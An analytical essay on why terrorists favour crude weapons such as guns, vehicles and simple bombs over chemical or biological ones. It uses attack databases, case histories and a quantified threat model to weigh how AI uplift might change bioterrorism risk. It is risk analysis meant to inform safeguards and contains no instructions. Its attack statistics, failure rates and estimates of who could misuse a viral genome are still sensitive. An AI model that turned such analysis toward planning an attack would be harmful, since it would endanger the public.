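# Why attackers choose crude means, and what that implies for AI misuse threat models

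## What counts as a crude method, and what a misuse threat model contains

Terrorists and other mass killers mostly use guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs. A few have tried chemical, biological or radioactive material instead, usually with poor results. This pattern long predates generative AI, but it now matters to AI companies, several of which test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model could, how serious that is depends partly on whether people who want to kill would use the help.

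On 12 June 2016, Omar Mateen killed 49 people and wounded 53 with an assault rifle and a pistol at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida (Rhodes 2016, *Case 86*). He seems to have had no significant connection to any terrorist organisation, and none had trained him. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, about a tenth as many as Mateen killed. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government.

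Two attacks are enough to show that a method's difficulty is separate from the number of people it kills, and that anyone who wants to explain attackers' choices has to measure both. They are too few to show which kind of weapon is deadlier in general.

### Crude and sophisticated means

A method is crude if it needs little skill, time, money or special material and has few steps that can fail. It is sophisticated if it needs even one of scarce skill, scarce material, long preparation, or many steps that must all succeed. Neither definition depends on how many people the method kills.

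Skill matters in judging whether a method is crude only when that skill is scarce. Rhodes calls Mateen a trained gunman, and his training may well have made him deadlier, but many people can fire a rifle. Fewer can do laboratory work, because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. Materials vary just as widely in availability, from a truck that anyone with a driving licence can rent to a pathogen that laboratories keep under guard.

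Long preparation requires patience and also puts an attacker at risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that extensive experimentation exposes a terrorist group to infiltration and surveillance.

The number of steps matters because the chances multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and there are no second tries. A two-step plan then works 81 per cent of the time, a ten-step plan about 35 per cent, and a twenty-step plan about 12 per cent. (Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which softens the effect, though each retry takes time and gives the police another chance to notice.)

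Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, distinguish the harmful agent from the weapon, which is the agent plus a means of delivery. They argue that for attackers without state backing, delivery often poses obstacles beyond those of the agent itself. The anthrax letters combined a sophisticated agent with unsophisticated delivery by post. They still count as a sophisticated means because hardly anyone could have prepared the spores.

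### Three hard cases

The attacks of 11 September 2001 look crude in some ways and far from crude in others. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that the attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. In *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the official US inquiry (the 9/11 Commission) put the cost at $400,000 to $500,000 over nearly two years, which is not much for a large organisation. The Commission judged the plotters' tradecraft "not especially sophisticated".

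The difficulty lay in coordination. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the plan, knew that it would take people, money and logistical support that only an extensive and well-funded organisation could provide. Some of the 19 operatives had to learn to fly. Yemeni recruits struggled to get American visas, so al Qaeda's planners had to rearrange the operation. The Commission listed what such an attack requires: leaders who can supervise it, sufficiently secure communications, a way to recruit and vet people, intelligence about the target, and the ability to move both people and money. Although the components were familiar and the plotters handled their money in ordinary ways, this was a sophisticated means by the definition above, because it took a long time and many things had to go right.

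The New Orleans attack raises the opposite problem. On New Year's Day 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a rented pickup truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Axios' *Terror attack suspect visited New Orleans during Halloween, FBI says* (2025) reports that he killed 14 people and injured at least 35, and that he had visited the city at least twice beforehand and filmed the street with camera glasses. On a loose reading of "long preparation", this planning would make the attack sophisticated. But the visits probably improved his chances only a little, and many people could have carried out a similar attack without them. The definition therefore has to count only the preparation that a method requires, which makes the truck a crude means.

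Jabbar also had home-made bombs. ABC News' *FBI says driver in New Orleans rampage acted alone* reported the FBI's conclusion that he had no accomplices, and said officials described the bombs as crude and had either made them safe or found that they didn't work. The truck caused all 14 deaths, since FOX 35 Orlando's *New Orleans attack latest* reported that every victim died of blunt force injuries.

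A home-made bomb sits near the border between crude and sophisticated. It takes more skill than driving does, its maker can hardly test it without attracting attention, and a single faulty part can ruin it. Much also depends on the maker. The Provisional IRA ran its own mortar programme, which Ackerman and Jacome count among the "genuinely impressive feats of engineering" that armed groups have managed in secret. They credit such successes to sustained resources, technical expertise, a safe haven and a culture of learning, and a lone beginner has few of these. It seems reasonable to class a simple device of a familiar type as crude and anything that needs a new design or rare ingredients as sophisticated, though some bombs will be hard to place.

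### The simplest method that serves the aim

Attackers do not always use the simplest method available, though people sometimes say so as a loose summary of the pattern. A kitchen knife is simpler than a rifle, and a rifle is far simpler than four hijacked airliners, but attackers have used all three.

The claim to test is that attackers use the simplest method that serves their aim. The 11 September plot was complex but fits this claim fairly well. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed told his interrogators that the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had taught him that explosives could be problematic and that he needed a more novel form of attack. Mohammed Atef, al Qaeda's chief of operations, reportedly studied traditional hijackings and rejected them because they were meant to win the release of prisoners, and al Qaeda wanted mass casualties. Al Qaeda also had no friendly country where it could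 land a plane and negotiate.

Al Qaeda's leaders then kept cutting the plan down. Mohammed had originally imagined ten hijacked aircraft, the tenth of which he would land himself before giving a speech to the media. The leaders were sceptical of the scale and complexity, and they dropped the speech. In the spring of 2000 Usama bin Ladin cancelled a parallel set of attacks on airliners in East Asia, evidently because he thought them too difficult to coordinate with the American ones. The leaders seem to have accepted difficulty where the aim required it and removed it elsewhere. But the evidence for this has weaknesses, because the 9/11 Commission relied heavily on reports of interrogations it did not control, could not speak to the interrogators, and was not certain that Atef's study had ever existed.

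The claim is also too easy to defend against counterexamples, because whatever method an attacker picks, someone can describe an aim for which it was the simplest choice. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to establish the aim independently of the method, from what the attackers wrote or said or from the targets they selected, and then check whether the attackers knew of an easier method that would have achieved it.

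Crude methods are enough for many aims. Byman and Subrahmanian, in the CSIS brief, observe that a vehicle attack, a shooting or an ordinary bombing can already produce fear, political polarisation, media attention and economic disruption, and call existing methods "effective enough". These methods would not satisfy someone who wanted to kill hundreds of thousands of people, or attackers for whom the weapon itself is part of the aim, such as Denys Ray Hughes and Thomas Leahy, two Americans whose fascination with poisons Ackerman and Jacome mention.

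Simplicity is only one of the things attackers may want. In 2007, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine qualities of an attractive weapon, under the acronym MURDEROUS. "Uncomplicated" is one of them, alongside "destructive", "reliable" and "enjoyable". Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, reduce this list and a similar one by Audrey Kurth Cronin to three considerations: what a tool can do, how easily the attacker can use it, and how it affects people as well as things. They conclude that terrorists favour tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. They also concede that nobody has validated either list empirically, so the lists are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about how attackers choose.

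### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of who might attack, by what method and through which steps, how likely the attack is to succeed, and what harm it would do. Much of the concern about AI misuse centres on threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The term CBRN refers to a class of harmful agents and doesn't imply sophistication or mass death. Ackerman and Jacome reserve "weapons of mass destruction" for CBRN weapons that would cause catastrophic casualties, widespread social disruption or devastating economic damage, and by that standard only nuclear weapons always qualify. Insurgents in Iraq used a crude chemical weapon when they added chlorine to vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the deaths were caused by the blast.

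Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a fully worked threat model. The actors are individuals or groups of up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The method is an engineered virus that spreads between people. The harm is an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model has six quantities, and in simplified form it comes to this:

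$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \Big(\sum_i A_i \, L_i \, O_i \, R_i\Big) \times E \times D$$

The sum covers three types of people: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

- $A$ is the number of people of that type.
- $L$ is the share of them who could do the laboratory work.
- $O$ is the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without anyone stopping them.
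- $R$ is the attempt rate, here the share of these capable people who would seriously try in a given year.
- $E$ is the chance that an attack sets off an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20 per cent.
- $D$ is the number of deaths if it does, for which the central estimate is 2.5 million.

The attempt rate, $R$, reflects attackers' choices. Righetti sets it at about 0.3 in a million for people with the relevant doctorate and much lower for everyone else. Because the terms are multiplied, a very small attempt rate keeps the total low even when many people have the ability, and a rate of zero would make the total zero. Ackerman and Jacome similarly argue that a technology poses no threat until some attacker recognises its potential, wants to adopt it and succeeds in doing so.

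The baseline is the risk without the AI system in question. It is not zero, since people already have textbooks, search engines and older AI models. Righetti estimates the baseline chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year. Uplift is how much using AI, instead of the tools already available, increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done.

Righetti estimates what uplift might do by supposing that a future AI system helps with operational planning and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. The scenario also assumes that the attempt rate doubles among people without the doctorate. With no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five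 forecasters with strong track records, gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent for the chance of an epidemic. All of these numbers are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

The exercise also shows how much a laboratory test leaves out of a risk estimate. A company that finds its model helps novices with virology has measured uplift on one step, $L$. It still needs the other five quantities to estimate how many more people are likely to die.

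### Two questions about attackers and AI

Do attackers favour the simplest adequate method? If they do, how should estimates of AI risk and the placement of safeguards change?

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises the question of whether the average American mass shooter, a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, would use a bioweapon instead of bullets if he could. Past shootings don't settle this, because the shooters never had that option.

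An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the most likely violent misuse of AI is to make conventional attacks more effective, since terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. That may well be right, but the most likely misuse isn't necessarily the most harmful. Righetti's AI scenario involves an event with about a 1 per cent annual chance of happening, yet its 14,000 expected deaths a year are at least comparable to the yearly toll from conventional terrorism. How seriously to take that figure depends heavily on the attempt rate, which is hard to infer from the behaviour of people who had no realistic way of making a virus.

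## What attackers have used, and what the records miss

Most terrorist attacks on record involve guns or explosives. The largest public collection, the *Global Terrorism Database* from START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, holds more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (2021), a study of weapons and casualties written for emergency doctors, excluded ambiguous cases and sorted the remaining 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 by weapon. Explosives accounted for 48.8 per cent of them and firearms for 26.8 per cent. Together they caused about 67 per cent of the deaths and 79 per cent of the injuries. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons accounted for 0.2 per cent, or roughly 340 attacks in fifty years.

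In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian give a slightly higher figure, over 80 per cent for guns and several types of bomb in the last decade. The difference isn't troubling, because the figures cover different periods and analysts have to decide how to count attacks whose weapon nobody identified.

The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Economics & Peace, gives more recent totals from a different source, a commercial database called TerrorismTracker. It counts 2,944 terrorist attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, down 22 and 28 per cent from the year before. Among the deadliest groups, armed attacks made up 78 per cent of Islamic State's 488 attacks, 76 per cent of the 147 by JNIM, a jihadist coalition in the Sahel, and half of the 595 by the Pakistani Taliban. Nearly 16 per cent of Islamic State's attacks were bombings. "Armed" probably doesn't always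 mean guns, since Islamic State fighters used blades to kill at least 43 people at a church in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The deaths in these global totals come mostly from wars, and only about one per cent of those in 2025 occurred outside countries in conflict. Figures from countries at peace are a better guide to the lone actors and tiny groups in Righetti's threat model, who have little in common with an insurgent force that can overrun an army base.

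START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) covers 310 attacks in the United States between 2015 and 2019, which killed 286 people besides the attackers. Firearms were involved in 27 per cent of the attacks, which accounted for 95 per cent of the deaths. In Western Europe, by contrast, five of the nine attacks that each killed or injured at least four people in 2019 involved knives or other blades. Two involved vehicles and two involved guns, though nobody fired in one of the gun attacks.

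START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), a newer and broader American dataset, gives preliminary figures for 1,306 plots and attacks between January 2023 and July 2024, including school and workplace attacks, planned hate crimes and plots that the police stopped. People used or planned to use firearms in 57 per cent of these, incendiary devices in 19 per cent, knives and other sharp objects in 9.5 per cent and explosives in 8.8 per cent. Vehicles featured in only 45 events but hurt or killed almost as many people per incident as guns did (1.77 against 1.84). CBRN weapons made up a few per cent at most.

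### How the choice varies

Terrorist groups differ in whether they favour guns or bombs. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) tried to explain this with data on more than 350 terrorist organisations. They argue that firing a gun puts the attacker at greater risk than planting a bomb, so a group with few recruits can't sustain a long campaign of shootings. Guns are also more precise, and a group that wants to keep order among a population needs them. On this account, small groups would tend to favour bombs, and groups that hope to govern would tend to favour guns if they have enough members.

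In their analysis, a group's goals and its size each affected its choice of weapon, as the theory predicted. Militias and groups whose goals cross national borders were exceptions. The second exception makes it harder to apply the theory to al Qaeda or Islamic State, the groups that have caused most of the worry about unconventional weapons. The choice of weapon may also affect a group's size, since fighting openly with rifles may attract more recruits.

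An earlier study, *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007), used a random sample of incidents from a database run by the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. It found that attackers used different weapons for different kinds of operation, that some weapons were much more versatile than others, and that groups differed a great deal in their approach to technology. A pooled average, such as 49 per cent for explosives, may therefore not describe any particular group.

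Both studies suggest that a group's circumstances affect its choice of weapon, but the studies mostly compare familiar methods with each other. If a group moves from bombs to guns as it grows, we learn little about what it would do with a pathogen.

Lone actors matter more for AI misuse, and the Institute for Economics & Peace attributes 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years to them. They were three times as likely as groups of two or more to carry an attack through. START says recent American terrorists rarely belong to any formal organisation, so the American figures above are a fair approximation of what people choose when they act alone, which is guns when they want to kill.

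The threefold advantage may be overstated. Two people who plot together have to communicate, which gives the police something to intercept, whereas a person who plots alone and gives up may leave no trace. The known plots would then include too few of the lone actors who failed. Righetti cites supporting research by Smith and colleagues, in which lone actors averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. It is unclear how much illegal activity took place during those five years, but lone actors had plenty of time to change their minds.

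### The record for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The best count of CBRN attempts is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, also at the University of Maryland. In the data Righetti uses, 263 of 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded, meaning only that the attacker got the weapon. In some of those 263 cases the attacker never used it, and in others the attacker used it but hurt nobody.

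Righetti also gives separate figures for individuals, for biological agents and for individuals who sought biological agents. Subtracting these from the totals gives a fuller breakdown:

| Who tried, and what they wanted | Attempts | Obtained it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, biological | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Individuals, other CBRN | 34 | 11 | 32% |
| All others, biological | 82 | 16 | 20% |
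| All others, other CBRN | 417 | 226 | 54% |

Individuals made only 14 per cent of all the attempts, but 59 per cent of theirs involved biological agents, compared with 16 per cent for everyone else. Classification may partly explain this difference, since researchers often count toxins such as ricin as biological, even though toxins don't spread as viruses can. Individuals were also about as successful as everyone else at obtaining biological agents, but with only ten successes in one group and sixteen in the other, reclassifying a handful of cases would change the comparison.

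Older counts include fewer incidents or define them more loosely. Tucker's introduction to the book *Toxic Terror* describes a 1994 survey by Harvey McGeorge that found more than 244 chemical and biological incidents in 26 countries since the First World War. About 60 per cent involved the use of an agent, 30 per cent were threats and 10 per cent went no further than acquisition. Only a quarter had a political motive. The rest were the work of criminals, mentally ill people, resentful employees and others, whom a strict definition of terrorism would exclude.

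The biosecurity researcher Seth Carus counted only biological cases. By 1998 he had found more than 110 alleged cases in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent. Among terrorists alone, he found 14 in the twentieth century who were interested in a biological weapon and eight who obtained one. His work can therefore support a figure of more than a hundred or of eight, depending on which actors and acts are counted.

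One of the few completed biological attacks took place in Oregon in 1984. Members of the Rajneeshee religious movement, who had settled in Wasco County and wanted control of its government, contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The attack was a trial run for a plan to swing a county election by making enough voters sick. Writing before the anthrax letters of 2001, Tucker called it the only known case of biological terrorism in the United States and described its delivery method as "crude and inherently limited". The limited method suited the attackers because they wanted to keep people at home on polling day and did not need to kill them.

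The case shows that a biological attack need not be an attempt at mass murder. It may also distort the statistics. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* reports a mean of about 29 injuries per biological attack and 50 per chemical attack, compared with roughly three for terrorist attacks in general, and presents this as a sign of the potential for mass casualties. But biological attacks are so rare that a single outbreak of 750 cases probably accounts for much of their average. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which injured more than a thousand people, must also raise the chemical average considerably. Most attacks of either kind probably injured far fewer people than the mean.

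Since then, terrorists have mostly used simple weapons. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that their experiments in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq produced only relatively crude weapons. Islamic State accounts for the largest cluster of cases. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) cites a private tally of 76 alleged chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, with very low casualties and no reported deaths. The tally lists chlorine in 28 of these attacks, sulphur mustard in 17 and an unspecified chemical in the other 31.

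### What the records leave out

A person who reads about anthrax for a month, gives up and attacks with a rifle instead will appear in the databases as a shooter. If they give up on the rifle too, they probably won't appear at all. Attack counts therefore underestimate the appeal of difficult methods if they are read as evidence of what people wanted to do.

American data on foiled plots give some idea of the size of this effect. In the START figures for 2023 and 2024, gun plots outnumbered bomb plots by about six to one (745 to 115). But attackers used the weapon against a target in only 26 per cent of the bomb plots, compared with 42 per cent of the gun plots, so the ratio among completed attacks was more than ten to one (316 to about 30). Counting only completed attacks would therefore make bombs seem much less popular than they were. It would also overstate the popularity of incendiary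 devices, because attackers carried out about 85 per cent of those plots.

Even this dataset misses a lot. The researchers include a foiled plot only if they have evidence that the plotter had picked a possible target and taken at least one practical step, such as getting a weapon or watching a building. They work entirely from news reports and public court records, so the dataset leaves out plots that an intelligence agency broke up in secret and plots that only the plotter knew about.

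Failed attempts are especially easy to miss when the attacker has to make something in private. Righetti warns that CBRN databases probably over-represent successes for this reason, which would make a success rate of 45 per cent too high. Righetti also treats the 57 per cent implied by Carus's eight out of 14 as an overestimate.

Successful attacks can also go unrecognized. In Oregon, health officials at first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. It was recognized as deliberate about a year later, after the movement's leader publicly accused some of his former aides. Without that accusation, one of the best-known biological attacks might still be recorded as accidental food poisoning. A poisoning that kills one elderly person could be mistaken for a natural death even more easily.

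Other errors inflate the record. The FBI opened 146 CBRN investigations in 1998, up from about a dozen a year before the late 1990s, but Tucker reports that around 80 per cent of alleged chemical and biological terrorism cases were hoaxes. Leitenberg thinks the tally of 76 Islamic State attacks may be substantially too high. It relied on claims by Islamic State and the Syrian government, both of which had reasons to exaggerate. The Syrian government also blamed insurgents for its own use of chlorine. International investigators verified only a handful of the alleged mustard attacks.

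Differing definitions make even ordinary terrorism hard to count consistently. START counted 14,840 victims killed in 2019, at the end of five years of decline. The Institute for Economics & Peace series, which begins in 2007, peaks at 10,882 deaths in 2015. Because START's 2019 count is higher than the Institute's peak, combining the two series would give a misleading trend.

The gun figures have the same problem. For 1970 to 2014, START (2015) put firearms at 37 per cent of attacks outside the United States in which the weapon was known, and at about a third of that share inside the country. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* puts the worldwide figure at 27 per cent. Both analyses use the same database, but they cover different years and treat doubtful or unknown cases differently.

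Figures within a single publication can conflict. The 2026 index lists 77 attacks with explosive drones in Colombia in 2024 and 2025, which killed ten people in total. Yet it also describes an August 2025 attack in which guerrillas used explosive drones against a police helicopter and killed 13 officers. Perhaps the institute classed that attack as something else. Either way, the accuracy of a count by weapon depends on hundreds of small decisions about how to label each event.

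### Waves

Attackers also copy one another, which an average over many years hides. The FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. Tucker suggests that heavy coverage in news reports, films and novels may have made such weapons glamorous to potential perpetrators. Real attacks can spread the same way. The Colombian groups began using explosive drones after watching how soldiers used them in Ukraine.

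Waves matter for forecasting because the events in them are not independent. A hundred and fifty people who got the idea of anthrax from the same news story tell us less about how often people think of it than 150 who came up with it separately. A quiet decade is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one widely reported success could set off a run of imitators. Even a method that has stayed at 0.2 per cent for fifty years could see such a run, and the historical average can't show when one might start.

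### Ricin and the size of the gap

Ricin, a plant toxin, shows how far actual attempts might outnumber public cases. About eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, depending on what counts as an incident. Some experts believe there are more than ten attempts a year. If they are right, there have been over 250 attempts since 2000, and the public has heard of about one in thirty.

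That isn't absurd, since many people who try to make a poison presumably fail or lose interest, and the police don't have to announce every case they find. The two numbers may also measure different things. If someone looks up ricin, buys a few supplies and then drops the idea, one expert might count that as an attempt and another might not.

Outsiders can't check claims about hidden attempts. Leitenberg recalls that around 2008 two American officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no evidence, he doubted them, and no such groups appeared in the following ten years. He also dismisses the reported al Qaeda ricin plots in France and Britain as spurious or trivial. It seems reasonable to believe that the public count is too low, probably by a lot, but not to rely heavily on any particular multiple.

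### Which conclusions survive

Guns and bombs would still dominate completed attacks even if the records missed most CBRN attacks. If the Global Terrorism Database had missed 29 of every 30 CBRN attacks and no attacks of any other kind, the CBRN share would rise from 0.2 per cent to just under 6 per cent. The real correction is surely smaller, since the ricin multiple concerns attempts, most of which never become attacks, and databases miss conventional attacks as well. START includes an attack only if at least one reliable source reported it, and describes its totals as conservative for places such as Syria and Yemen.

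It is even safer to say that CBRN attacks with very large death tolls are rare. Investigators might blame a deliberate salmonella outbreak on bad hygiene, but thousands of deaths would prompt a much larger investigation, which would probably find the cause. We can reasonably conclude that no terrorist has yet killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, but not that hardly anyone has tried.

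Success rates are much less reliable. The CBRN database has 130 attempts to obtain a biological agent, of which 26, or 20 per cent, succeeded. Nothing in the public record rules out that the database contains every success but only one failure in ten. If so, there were about 1,040 failures, and the success rate was between 2 and 3 per cent.

Hidden failures therefore mean that more people try than the records show, and that each is less likely to succeed. For the past, these two corrections roughly cancel out, because the number of successes stays the same. They may not cancel out in future if something raises the success rate, so the number of failed attempts matters for estimates of AI uplift. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point would add about one success among the 130 people in the database, but about eleven among 1,066.

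## Four explanations for choosing the simpler method

There are at least four possible reasons why guns and bombs dominate the record. The constraint explanation is that attackers cannot manage anything harder. The preference explanation is that simple methods serve their aims better. The reliability explanation is that attackers fear a harder method will fail, take too long or get them caught. The attention explanation is that they copy attacks they have seen and never weigh the alternatives.

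All four explanations fit the attack statistics about equally well, but they imply different results if a harder method became easier, which is the change AI might bring. If attackers avoid harder methods because they can't carry them out, help with the difficult steps should lead to more attacks using those methods, whereas the same help should make little difference if attackers don't want the weapon.

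### Attackers as people who choose

Much of the research starts from the rational choice perspective in criminology, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s. They assume that offenders expect to gain something from a crime, such as money, status, revenge or excitement, and that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, if only briefly. They allow that offenders may weigh these badly, since offenders are often short of time and information.

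A simple formula helps to keep the four explanations apart. Suppose an attacker values a method at

$$U = pV - C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, $V$ is what success would be worth to them, and $C$ is the cost in effort, time, money and risk. Under the constraint explanation, $p$ is close to zero for the harder method, or $C$ is more than the attacker can pay. Under the preference explanation, the harder method has a lower $V$, or its extra $V$ isn't worth the extra $C$. Under the reliability explanation, the attacker cares about $p$ more than the formula allows and will give up a lot of $V$ for a safer bet. Under the attention explanation, the attacker never works out $U$ for the harder method at all.

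Gill, Marchment and colleagues, in *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, looked for this kind of weighing in terrorists' autobiographies. They read more than 80, according to a summary from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. One was by Michael Stone, a loyalist who attacked an Irish republican funeral in Belfast in 1988. Stone usually put his odds at 50:50. He put them at 60:40 against him or worse for the funeral, but thought the chance to kill the republican leadership was worth the risk. He had earlier ruled out attacking a politician at home because the security was too good. Other autobiographers hardly planned, and one IRA member recalled operations that took minutes to arrange.

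Autobiographies are weak evidence on this point because the people who wrote them had time to reflect and usually had reasons to present themselves as disciplined soldiers. Also, most of CREST's examples concern the choice of target or timing, and few involve a choice between an easy weapon and a hard one.

A group's actions are better evidence than its members' writings. Jacob Shapiro reviewed the research for Forest's *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (2012) and concluded that terrorist groups try to match means to ends, with limited and imperfect information. In Israel, for example, groups sent their more skilled operatives against harder targets. Shapiro also stresses that groups often miscalculate, and calls the 11 September attacks the most obvious example of an operation that defeated its own purpose.

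Some attackers may not be strategic even in this loose sense. *What is on Terrorists' Minds?* (2015), a blog summary of work by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, reports their view that rational models suit sympathisers but often fail for active and suicidal terrorists. They recommend treating terrorists as short-sighted people whose anger can cloud their aims and note that angry people take more risks. Short-sightedness would favour whatever weapon is at hand, while a taste for risk might favour a plan that is unlikely to succeed. But if that plan takes months of careful work, the anger has to last as long, so short-sighted attackers seem unlikely to use sophisticated means.

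### What makes a weapon attractive

Clarke and Graeme Newman applied the rational choice perspective to terrorists' weapons. In the COPS Office's *Policing Terrorism*, a 2008 guide for American police chiefs, they say terrorists value weapons that are multipurpose, undetectable, removable (meaning portable), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user, a list they shorten to MURDEROUS. They call availability perhaps the most important of the nine. They argue that weapons of mass destruction meet few of these requirements because such weapons are hard to get and use, have unpredictable effects and may harm the attackers' own sympathisers.

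Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of security and technology, drew up a similar list from the history of dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) summarises her as saying that attackers look for technology that is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective. It should also be useful in many settings, work well with other technologies, carry symbolic weight and lend itself to unexpected uses. An Air University Press summary of her book adds that the technology is "no longer cutting-edge".

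Neither list can show which of the four explanations is right, because each mixes them. "Obtainable" and "uncomplicated" are about what attackers can manage. "Reliable", "undetectable" and "safe" are about what they fear, and "destructive" and "enjoyable" are about what they want. A pistol does well on nearly all of these criteria, so we can't tell from its popularity which one matters.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin point out that no one has validated either list. Clarke and Newman write that they arrived at MURDEROUS "by trying to think like terrorists" and that they expect research to refine it.

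The same two authors produced a companion list for targets, EVIL DONE. Monaghan, Slocombe and colleagues applied it, with some additions from a later framework, to 184 cases of terrorism in the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2021. They reported on ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism website, that the first four qualities (exposed, vital, iconic and legitimate) were less useful than some of the others for understanding what makes a target attractive. Since half of one plausible list did poorly, parts of MURDEROUS may also do poorly when tested.

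### Inability

The constraint explanation requires that some attackers want a harder method and would use it if they could. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin accept this in part, since they think attackers rarely use chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely because they are hard to make and deploy. The most direct evidence is the record of failed attempts, because people who tried and failed clearly had the interest. More than half of the 581 known attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon failed, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had far more money and scientific training than most.

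Dynamite made a harder method of attack easier. After its invention in 1867, anarchists used it in hundreds of bombings around the world. According to Hammes, Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives, and that regulation later helped to reduce such bombings in Europe. Both findings fit the constraint explanation, but the clustering is weaker evidence than it first appears. 150 miles is a long way, and factories presumably stood near the cities and mines where political and labour conflict was worst, so bombings might have clustered there anyway.

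Estimates of how many people could make a biological weapon vary widely. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' guesses at how many Americans have the resources to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, who works on biosecurity, put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

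The constraint explanation can still be true even if thousands of people already have the ability and none of them uses it, because very few people of any profession want to commit mass murder. At Righetti's attempt rate for people with the relevant doctorate, about 0.3 in a million a year, 10,000 capable people would produce one serious attempt roughly every 330 years. We should therefore expect several decades without an attempt from this group, and such a period is only weak evidence about what less skilled people would do with the same ability.

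If the constraint explanation is right, making a harder method easier should help people who are already trying it succeed more often, and it might lead people to start who had never tried because they knew they would fail. Righetti's AI scenario includes both effects. The size of the change depends on how many obstacles remain. A plan with five independent steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Making one step certain raises that to only about 6 per cent, because the other four can still fail.

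### Aims that crude means already meet

Byman and Subrahmanian lean towards the preference explanation when they call existing methods "effective enough". Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, combines it with the constraint explanation, saying that biological weapons are rare both because they are hard to make and because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and can't easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. Olvera argues that a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable for almost any practical aim.

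Statistical evidence suggests that a group's aims affect its choice of weapons. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, studied 69,540 attacks by 600 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2015. They argue that a group with limited aims, such as a change of policy, tries to wear a government down with frequent and efficient attacks. A group with maximalist aims, such as revolution or secession, can't expect a government to concede, so it tries to provoke an overreaction that will bring it recruits. As they predicted, groups with limited aims made more use of conventional weapons, and groups with maximalist aims more use of "sensational" ones.

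But their sensational category includes explosives and incendiaries, many of which are crude, so their finding doesn't show that ambitious groups turn to sophisticated weapons. If anything, their data suggest the opposite. By their classification, groups with maximalist aims carried out about 86 per cent of the attacks, yet only 0.2 per cent of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database involved CBRN weapons. Maximalist aims evidently aren't enough to make a group use such weapons.

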